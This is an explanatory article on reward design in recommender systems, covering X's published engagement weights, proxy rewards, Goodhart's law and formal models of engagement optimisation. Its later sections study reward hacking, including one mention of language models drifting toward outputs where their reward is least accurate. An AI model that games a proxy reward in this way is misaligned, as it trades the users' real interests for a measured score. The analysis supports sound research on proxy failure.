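# Reward design under uncertainty in sequential recommendation, and the risk of optimising engagement as a proxy

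## How a recommender system chooses items and what its reward is made of

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see next from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Online shops use one to order products, news sites to order articles, and social networks and video apps to fill a feed. In most of these systems, the company records what people click, watch, skip and answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the choice of items to increase a number computed from those records, which engineers call the reward.

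Early systems only predicted a rating or a click for each pair of user and item, and were judged by their prediction error. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how later models treated a user's history as an ordered sequence, and how methods after that also counted a recommendation's effect on the user's later behaviour. Counting later behaviour makes recommendation a sequential decision problem, so the mathematics of such problems applies to it.

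### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which models an agent that repeatedly acts and observes the result. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, each step *t* begins when someone opens the app or scrolls past the last loaded item. The system holds a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, a set of numbers that encodes the user's profile, the context and past interactions. A rule called the policy, written π, maps this state to an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, which is an item or a list of items. The user responds by liking, skipping, watching for forty seconds or leaving, and a function that the designers fixed in advance converts the response into a reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. The system also adds the response to the history, so the next request starts from a new state *s<sub>t+1</sub>*.

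"Markov" means that the next step is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. This holds only roughly for people, because the state contains what the app has recorded and leaves out things like the user's mood or whether their bus is about to arrive. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the user as only partially observable.

The goal is a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

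$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i}\right]$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one video earns a reward of 1 and the user then closes the app, while the first episode of a series earns 0.6 now and leads to another 0.6 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the series is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, so the system recommends it over the video. If γ is 0.5, the series is worth only 0.9 and the system recommends the video. With γ = 0, future rewards don't count, and the system shows the item with the largest expected immediate reward, as traditional ranking methods do.

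No company can follow every user through every possible future, so the learning algorithm estimates this sum. A value function *V(s)* predicts the return from a given state, and a second function, *Q(s, a)*, predicts the return from taking a particular action in that state. After each request, the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the new state, and adjusts the old estimate accordingly. This method is temporal-difference learning. Suppose the algorithm had predicted *V(s<sub>t</sub>)* = 5, and the user's response earned a reward of 1 and led to a state with an estimated value of 4.8. With γ = 0.9, the better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32, so the algorithm raises its old estimate slightly. Because *V* and *Q* predict only sums of *r*, any flaw in what *r* represents affects every choice the policy makes.

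The number of possible actions is a practical obstacle. Wang and colleagues fix the list at six items, so even a catalogue of 1,000 items allows 1,000<sup>6</sup>, or 10<sup>18</sup>, ordered lists if items may repeat. Large feeds commonly avoid this problem by scoring candidates one at a time and building the list afterwards.

### Learning from what earlier policies showed

In textbook reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions and improves based on the results. A company with real users has good reason to limit such trials, because a bad policy shows people bad recommendations and they may leave. The company also already has an enormous record of what its earlier policies showed and how users responded. Most systems therefore learn largely from this logged data. Learning a multi-step policy from logged data alone, without trying it on users, is called offline reinforcement learning.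 Even Wang and colleagues, whose method is meant for a policy that keeps acting and learning, ran their experiments in simulators built on public datasets.

A log contains responses only to items that the earlier policy showed. Suppose a user watched some football in her first week, and the policy then showed her 500 football clips and two about pottery. The log now supports a precise prediction of how she responds to football, but contains almost no evidence about how she responds to pottery. A new model trained on this log will favour football, so the new policy will show more of it and the next log will contain an even larger share of football. Statisticians call this selection bias, because the process that decided which cases to record favoured some over others. Placement adds to the bias, since an item gets more clicks at the top of a list than at the bottom.

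Past choices also affect how to interpret the responses in the log. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used two datasets, one of recommendations sent at random and one of recommendations chosen by an algorithm. They caution that if the algorithm has long been optimised for clicks, users in the algorithmic dataset may click more for reasons unrelated to the items being better for them.

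A standard correction for skew of a known size is to weight each record by the inverse of the probability that the earlier policy would show that item to that user. A record of an item with a probability of 0.01 counts a hundred times, while one with a probability of 0.5 counts twice. On average this removes the earlier policy's skew, but it makes the results unstable because one odd response can count a hundredfold. It also cannot correct for items that the earlier policy never showed.

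The other remedy is to show some items deliberately to learn about them. Milli and colleagues note that platforms commonly have some random data, because their tests often compare a new algorithm with a randomised baseline. The feed of X, formerly Twitter, has a built-in way to show such items. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the code that X published in August 2026, the ranker can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed.

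A recommender system's training data may affect its behaviour more than its algorithm does. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than two copies of the same algorithm trained on different data.

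### Adding up engagement signals

The decision process leaves the reward open. Designers would like it to measure how good an item is for the user, but nobody records that. What the company does record are engagement signals, meaning user actions such as a click, a reply or a number of seconds watched. The usual construction has three steps. A model predicts, for each candidate item, the probability that this user will perform each action. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, and then it adds up the products:

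$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,P(y_k=1\mid u,i)$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the item, *y<sub>k</sub>* equals 1 if the user performs action *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight for that action. After the user responds, applying the same weights to the actions they took gives the observed reward. The score calculated beforehand is the expected value of that reward, even when the actions are related, as when people who reply also tend to like. A model that predicts this expected value is a reward model.

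Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. For one user, post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.03 chance of each.

- Post A scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20.
- Post B scores 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.33.

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it as post A. This order holds only while the weight for replies is above 3.5. At 3.5 the two posts tie at 0.135, and at lower weights post A ranks first. Whoever sets the weight is judging how much a reply tells us about a post, and people reply to posts they dislike as well as to posts they enjoy.

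The weighted sum also scores each action separately. A click followed by a long read may mean something quite different from a click followed by a complaint, but the click adds the same amount to the reward in both cases. Milli and colleagues describe this linear combination as the standard approach and name its separate treatment of actions as one of its limits.

### The weights that Twitter and X have published

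Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considered the formula for combining predictions the most important part of the release, and the first such formula that any major social media platform had made public. Twitter changed the formula's weights too often to keep them in the code, so it stored them separately and had to publish them in their own file.

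PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media software, reproduces the April 2023 weights, citing Twitter's file, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives matching figures under their parameter names. These weights were already a revision. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports an earlier reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, compared with 13.5 in the revised file.

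X has since replaced that system. Its current repository is xai-org/x-algorithm on GitHub. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X first released the code on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish it and to do so again every four weeks. In the repository's notes of 15 May, X (2026) says its feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning search finds elsewhere, and ranks them all with a model adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI.

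X then released the weights on 13 August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes the news site TechCrunch, which reports that the release includes the parameters for weighting signals and that Keith Coleman, an X vice-president, claims outsiders can run parts of the ranking system themselves. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld some components, naming the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

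*X published the real rules of reach*, by the agency Foreground Digital (2026), has the fullest list of the August values. Social Media Today, relaying a Business Insider analysis, gives the same figures for the main signals, apart from rounding. A dash in the table means that year's list has no such entry.

| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
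| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Visit to the author's profile, then a like or reply | 12 | – |
| Opening the conversation, then a like or reply | 11 | – |
| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | 10 | – |
| Copying the link to the post | – | 20 |
| Quoting the post, or sending it in a direct message | – | 5 each |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
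| Each second of viewing time | – | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" and similar negative feedback | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights in a column matter, because doubling every weight would not change the order of posts. The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, the same ratio as in the example of posts A and B. Viewing time is new. Narayanan had noted with approval that the 2023 formula apparently contained no prediction of passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post.

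The weights have kept changing. In October 2026 Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and a search model that looks for posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* adds that X has not disclosed how much the new models count relative to the older signals. Around the start of December, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by an X user named Peter Mick, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" at −55.72, and reported that the second had changed four times since August. Mick also found a new label for posts that fish for replies. Predicted replies no longer add to the score of a post with this label, but he could not confirm that X had switched it on. His figures come from one person's AI-assisted reading of the code, so they are weaker evidence than the August list.

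As JOPR explains, the weights in such tables multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. After the August release, many people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 and the report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. According to a comment in X's own file, which Foreground Digital and JOPR both describe, the weights reflect how often an action occurs as well as how much X values it. A rare action needs a large weight to have much effect, so the weight of 20 for copying a link does not prove that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like.

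The system then adjusts the summed scores, mostly because the user sees a list rather than a single post. According to JOPR, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75 per cent, and another step balances score against variety. Other adjustments serve the company. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, although Narayanan warned that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience.

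### Who sets the weights

Data about likes and replies cannot determine how much a reply should count, so people at the company have to decide. Milli and colleagues call the resulting objectives ad hoc. In practice, engineers and product managers propose weights and use experiments to choose among them.

The experiment is an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to two groups, runs the feed with the old weights for one and the new weights for the other, and compares the groups after some days or weeks. Suppose the company is testing whether to raise the reply weight from 5 to 10. If the second group spends 31.4 minutes a day in the app against 31.0 in the first, and the difference is larger than chance would produce, the company adopts the new weight. Random assignment makes this a sound way to measure the change's effect on minutes per day, but the test provides no evidence about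 whether minutes per day is the right thing to compare.

A platform thus ranks posts within a feed by a weighted sum, and chooses between different weightings by a company-wide metric. After many rounds of testing, the weights reflect whatever moved the metric, which may have little to do with what anyone thinks a reply is worth to the reader. Companies seldom say which metric they use to decide. When Musk announced the October changes, he also posted a chart of "daily user active seconds", which at least indicates that X's management watches that figure. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of experts on feed design, asks platforms to disclose both their weights and the metrics by which they measure long-term value to users. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone which metric the company chose them to improve.

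### Value, proxy and three kinds of uncertainty

User value is how good an item, or a sequence of items, is for the user. The system never observes user value, so it maximises a measurable number instead, such as the weighted sum, which is called the proxy reward. Milli and colleagues note that the two can differ because a person may reply out of anger, click only to find out what an item is, or keep watching out of temptation. They also point out that an explicit like is better evidence of value than a click.

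Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Someone who watches celebrity gossip every evening but says in a survey that she would like less of it has revealed one preference and stated another. Engagement signals are mostly evidence of revealed preferences. Neither kind of preference is the same as user value, because people act on impulse, misremember, and give answers that flatter them.

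A designer who relies on a predicted reward can be wrong in three ways, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *y* be the reward that the system observes after showing an item once, *r̄* the average it would observe over endless repetitions, *r̂* the model's prediction, and *v* the user value, on the convenient fiction that value has the same units as reward. Then

$$y=\bar r+(y-\bar r),\qquad \hat r-v=(\hat r-\bar r)+(\bar r-v)$$

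The term *y − r̄* is feedback noise, the random variation in how the same user responds to the same item. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who skips an item she would have liked because something else has caught her attention. More data improves the estimate of the average response but doesn't reduce this noise. Even if we knew that a user's reply probability was 0.03, we couldn't be sure whether she would reply on a given occasion.

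Estimation uncertainty is doubt about *r̂ − r̄*, and it comes from having little data. If 20 people have seen a new post and one has replied, the estimated reply rate is 5 per cent with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 1 per cent or 12. If 20,000 people have seen it and 1,000 have replied, the estimate is still 5 per cent, but the standard error is about 0.15 points. Because of selection bias, this uncertainty is greatest for items that earlier policies rarely showed, such as pottery for the football viewer.

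The remaining term, *r̄ − v*, is proxy error, the gap between the proxy reward and user value. For example, a model could perfectly predict every reply probability for a user who replies mainly to correct people who irritate her. It would have no estimation uncertainty left, but it would still rank the irritating posts first, and a longer log would not change that. For the same reason, a method that penalises uncertain predictions can protect against thin data while leaving proxy error unchanged.

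Engineers cannot tell from a single response whether they are seeing feedback noise, estimation uncertainty or proxy error. When a user scrolls past a post with a high score, she may have been distracted, the score may have been based on twenty views, or she may have enjoyed the post and felt no need to press anything. Engineers can measure feedback noise by looking at how responses vary across many similar occasions. They can gauge estimation uncertainty by training several models on different samples of the log and comparing their predictions. They cannot check for proxy error in a comparable way because the log does not record user value, so they need other evidence, such as users' answers when asked whether a post was worth their time.

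## Why the most engaging item need not be the most valuable one

Proxy error does harm when it varies between items, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. A system that maximises the proxy reward picks the highest-scoring items, which tend to include those whose scores most exceed their value. Researchers have built several mathematical models of how this happens on recommendation platforms. Most are simple enough to check by hand, but all rest on assumptions that real users, platforms and creators may not satisfy.

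### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, long viewing is fair evidence that people liked a video when an app ranks videos by date, but an app that ranks by viewing time also promotes videos that people keep watching for other reasons.

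Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms behind the law. In one of them, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some unrelated error, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. Suppose each video's score is its value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution around zero with the same spread. Videos that score 4 then have an average value of only 2. The error may come from having too little data. Among thousands of new posts with 20 views each, for example, the posts with the highest reply rates rank there partly by chance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to correct, because Bayesian statistics can shrink a high score towards the average. But shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged, so shrinkage improves a ranking only if engineers know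 which scores are less reliable and shrink those more.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not outside it. Among people who watch for between ten minutes and an hour each evening, those with better recommendations may well watch longer. That pattern is weak evidence about a feed that keeps some of them watching for five hours. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the same failure in language models. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data behind its reward, where the reward is least accurate.

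In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers are both longer and better, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better. On a video app, thorough tutorials may be useful but too long to finish in one sitting, so people save them for later. If the app promotes whatever people save, it will show more long videos, including long-winded ones.

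In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy on purpose. On a recommendation platform this is usually a creator, such as one who ends every post with a question to collect replies. The label for reply-fishing posts that Mick found in X's code targets this behaviour.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies between goal and measure are, which is the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. Suppose most posts get replies roughly in line with their value, but one in a thousand starts an argument and gets fifty times as many. If posts are ranked by replies, the ones that start arguments will fill the top of the ranking,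 however well replies track value for the rest.

### Long sessions that users regret

People often do more of something than they would choose on reflection. A party guest may finish a bowl of crisps without really wanting to, and a host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform in the host's position. Its owners' sole aim is to make users happy, but they can observe only how long each user stays.

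In the model, a user watches a stream of items, and two decision processes share control of when she stops. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. The other is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to watch another, which the authors call moreishness.
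- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the user on reflection still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item while she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes.

When an item triggers the impulse, the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise the reflective process is in control, and she leaves if she has had enough.

A session therefore has two stages. The user wants to watch for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she gets nothing from the items, but each one still has probability *p* of drawing her into another. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each costing her *W*. Expected utility and expected engagement, measured as the number of items watched, are

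$$\text{utility}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \text{engagement}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The second term lowers her utility in the first formula and benefits the platform in the second. If her utility would be negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero. With *W* = 1 and *v* = 3, the formulas give these results.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Utility | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
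| Slightly moreish | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.75 | 5.25 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 14 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.909 | 0.8 | 0 | 15 |
| Not moreish, with longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.929 | 28 | 14 |

Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.9 nearly triples engagement and removes about nine-tenths of the user's utility. She still visits, because a utility of 1 is better than staying away. A platform that maximises engagement would raise *p* further, to 10/11, where her utility is zero. Any increase beyond that makes her quit, and her engagement drops from 15 to zero. Engineers who had seen session length rise in each experiment would have no warning of this. They also couldn't distinguish the second row from the fourth, because average session length is 14 items in both, even though utility is 1 in one and 28 in the other.

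Moreishness isn't always bad, because impulsive appeal and real value can rise together. Suppose an item's value is 3 + *p* instead of a fixed 3, with *q* still 0.8. Utility then rises with engagement, from 10 at *p* = 0 to about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55, but engagement is a good guide to utility only up to that point. Beyond it, engagement keeps growing while utility falls, reaching zero at *p* = 0.94 with sessions of nearly 20 items.

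Kleinberg and colleagues then prove a general result about any set of content that a platform could offer. If the content in the set that maximises engagement and the content that maximises utility strictly disagree, then the engagement-maximising content is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving her less value per item, or both.

The second case can arise without impulse. With *p* = 0, a short tutorial with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5 yields a utility of 4 from two items, while a padded series with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8 yields 2.5 from five. The user chooses freely at every step and watches more of the series because it takes longer to give her what she came for. In general, if the engagement-maximising content is no more moreish than the utility-maximising content, its longer sessions must come from a higher *q*. With a higher *q* and no extra utility lost to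 impulse, it can yield less utility only if its value per item is lower.

The model is not based on data, and some of its assumptions favour platforms. One is that items are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so a long evening of watching doesn't strengthen tomorrow's impulse, as it might with an addictive habit. Another is that the user correctly predicts her own expected utility. If content has *p* = 0.95 but she believes it is 0.8, she expects a utility of 6, opens the app, and gets −9. When users misjudge themselves like this, maximising engagement can push their utility well below zero.

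Kleinberg and colleagues also use the reflective process to define what is good for the user. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment has value of its own would count a smaller loss in the second stage. The model behaves in a qualitatively similar way if an item's value fades steadily during a session instead of stopping at a random moment.

### Clicks do not measure how much people care

Engagement can also fail as a proxy for value even when users always choose what they like best. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), this happens because a click counts the same whether the item was slightly better than nothing or the best thing the user saw all year.

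Their platform shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same value *V* for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − *f*)/*f* to a small fraction *f* of users, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. If *f* is 0.01, niche items are worth 99 to one user in a hundred. Each option, including leaving, also gets a random boost on each occasion, and the user takes whichever comes out best. Under the standard logit model of choice, a pair of items with values *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> gives

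$$P(\text{click})=\frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}},\qquad \text{expected utility}=\ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right)$$

With *V* = 1, a user shown two popular items clicks on 84.5 per cent of visits and gets a utility of 1.86 per visit. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers these figures to 75.5 per cent and 1.41 if the user dislikes the niche. For a fan who values the niche item at 99, the replacement raises the click rate by only about 15 percentage points, to almost 100 per cent, but increases utility more than fiftyfold, to about 99.

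Besbes and colleagues prove that when *f* is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement always shows everyone only popular items, because the few extra clicks from fans don't make up for the clicks lost while looking for those fans. It also never identifies the fans, much like the football-heavy feed in the previous section.

Their alternative is a heuristic called PEAR, for "posterior-based exploration-driven adaptive recommendations". It starts with a probability *f* that each user is a fan, and shows them one popular and one niche item. After each visit it updates this probability with Bayes' rule, based on whether the user chose the niche item. If the probability falls below *f*, it shows the user only popular items from then on. When *f* is tiny, a fan picks the niche item almost every time, so one visit without that choice is nearly conclusive evidence that the user is not a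 fan. Other users pick it by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so for them the trial lasts 1.1 visits on average.

The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items, as *f* approaches zero, for four values of the discount factor γ.

| γ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

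A platform that looks far ahead gives up almost no engagement, because the trial is short, while the fans it finds benefit on every later visit. This supports the claim that a small loss of engagement can produce a large gain in utility, but the size of the gain depends on how the model values niche items. The model assumes that as fans become rarer, each one enjoys niche items more, without limit, so that together they always add about 1 unit of average utility per visit. Adding that unit to the 1.86 from popular items gives the 54 per cent gain. Everyone else is slightly worse off, because the trial gives them a poor second item for about one visit. If one user in a hundred were a fan and valued niche items at 10 instead of 99, the long-run gain would be about 4 per cent.

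The model also has only one kind of niche item. A real catalogue may have hundreds, and testing 100 kinds one after another would take about 110 visits, which is roughly as far ahead as a platform with γ = 0.99 looks. Numerical experiments relaxed some of the other assumptions: the platform didn't know the values in advance, and users' liking for the niche followed a range of distributions. A cruder heuristic showed mixed pairs for a fixed period and then whichever type the user had chosen more often. When γ was 0.999 and few enough users liked the niche, it still gained a lot of utility while losing little engagement. All the experiments assumed that users' tastes stayed fixed and that users never tired of what they were shown.

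### Leaving something out of the reward

A designer might respond by adding more signals to the reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens if the reward still omits something people care about. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one attribute requires reducing another. The designer writes a proxy that covers fewer than *L* of these attributes, and an optimiser keeps increasing it.

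One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The designers can measure revenue and, with more effort, engagement quality, so the proxy covers only these two.

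Suppose the platform begins with a chronological feed in which the two measured attributes are at 1 each, while diversity and well-being are at 7 each. Utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the optimiser shifts resources, all four attributes reach 5, where utility peaks at 20 and the proxy is 10. The optimiser continues because the proxy can still grow. It ends with the measured attributes at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, so the proxy and utility are both 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start.

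Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Their main theorem gives the condition under which utility can be driven arbitrarily low. Call a state acceptable if it is feasible and its utility is at least *u*, and suppose that for every *u* the set of acceptable states is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any incomplete proxy and any *u*, however low, optimisation ends with utility at or below *u*, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set of acceptable states is not closed and bounded for every *u*, there is some incomplete proxy that can be optimised without driving utility arbitrarily low.

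The condition holds most naturally because of diminishing returns. The first gains in revenue or viewing time may be worth what they displace, but later gains are worth less and displace more. The "far enough" clause also matters, because a floor on the attributes limits the loss. In the example, no attribute falls below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1. Diversity on a single feed has a similar floor, since a feed can't show fewer than one kind of thing, but it is harder to say what the floor for community well-being would be.

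The theorem also assumes that the optimiser never stops and that nobody changes the proxy. Real ranking systems stop well short of an optimum, and X has changed its weights several times in a year. But an A/B test judged on minutes per day would not show when to change the weights, because in the example the measured attributes are still rising when utility starts to fall.

### How creators respond to the reward

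The models so far hold the catalogue fixed, but in practice creators learn what ranks well and make more of it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a recommendation by spending effort on quality, which users like, and on gaming tricks such as clickbait or provocation, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Each creator publishes one item, and the platform then shows an arriving user the most engaging item that is at least as good for her as leaving.

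In a simple linear version, engagement is quality plus tricks, and the user's utility is quality minus tricks plus the baseline value of content made with no effort. A unit of quality takes a creator one unit of effort, and a unit of tricks takes *k* units, where *k* is less than 1. A creator who wants more engagement will add tricks until any more would make the user leave. To go further, the creator must add some quality to keep her, which allows more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and tricks take some effort, items with more tricks also have at least as much quality, so the model predicts clickbait headlines on good articles.

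Suppose two creators compete for an audience worth 1 and the baseline is zero. Everything they publish then has equal amounts of quality and tricks, with quality costing 1 per unit and tricks costing *k*. In equilibrium, each creator's spending is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the winner spends 2/3 on average. The average quality of what users see is therefore 2/3 divided by 1 + *k*, which is 0.67 when tricks are free and 0.44 when *k* is 0.5. Making tricks more expensive lowers quality because creators only invest in quality to make up for the tricks.

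Immorlica and colleagues suggest on these grounds that a platform could raise quality by being more open about its metric, since openness makes gaming easier. X's publication of its weights would be a case of such openness. In the two-creator example, though, users don't benefit from the extra quality because it comes with an equal amount of extra tricks, and their utility is zero whatever *k* is.

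Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. If the platform picks at random among acceptable items, creators have no reason to put in extra effort, and users get plain content at its baseline value. If it ranks by engagement, creators add tricks that wipe out that value. Immorlica and colleagues also find cases, where users differ in their tolerance for tricks, in which ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality would once creators have adapted. A short A/B test on a fixed catalogue would miss this because it would end before creators had changed what they make.

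The evidence from real posts is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users each rated how angry the author seemed in several tweets. They used anger as the measure of gaming and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The correlation between anger and likes was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets, it was 0.05 and nearly zero, respectively. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation for all tweets is higher than for either political or non-political tweets, so part of it reflects differences between the two groups. Likes are also an engagement signal, and if anger attracts them directly, the same correlation would appear even if angrier tweets were no better.

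In this model, users judge an item correctly before they open it, so a misleading headline never fools them, which is an odd simplification for a model of clickbait. If headlines did mislead users, they would sometimes accept items that leave them worse off, and creators would need less quality to offset their tricks.

### Reward hacking, and when a proxy is harmless

Computer scientists use the term reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. Write *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function, and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) for its return under another. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

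$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Almost no proxy meets this standard. Suppose a feed can show a tutorial, a news report or a piece of gossip, worth 3, 1 and 0 to the user. The proxy scores them 3, 1 and 1, so its only error is to score gossip as high as news. If the feed must always show the same item, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. If the feed can mix items, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Showing the tutorial 10 per cent of the time and gossip otherwise has a proxy return of 1.2 and a value of 0.3, while always showing news has a proxy return of 1 and a value of 1.

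Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If policies may choose items at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so even a small difference in relative weights puts some pair of mixtures in the wrong order. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as in the feed that can't mix.

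Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict. A proxy can be hackable without leading to hacking. In the example, a system that fully maximised the proxy would always show the tutorial, which is also best for the user. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a platform would worry about. It starts with a reference policy, such as the current feed, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the formal version, in which hacking is possible if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The tutorial feed passes this test, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender fails it because it falls from 16 to 14.1.

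Some proxies are nearly harmless even under full optimisation. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement costs users little if no available content is very moreish and all of it has similar value per item. If *p* never exceeds α and every item's average value is within β of *v*<sub>0</sub>, the loss of utility is at most

$$2\beta\,T+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where *T* is the session length under the content that is best for the user. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, *v*<sub>0</sub> = 3 and sessions of five items, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a utility of around 10. An app for language exercises of similar quality might satisfy these conditions, but a general video feed with everything from lectures to pranks probably would not.

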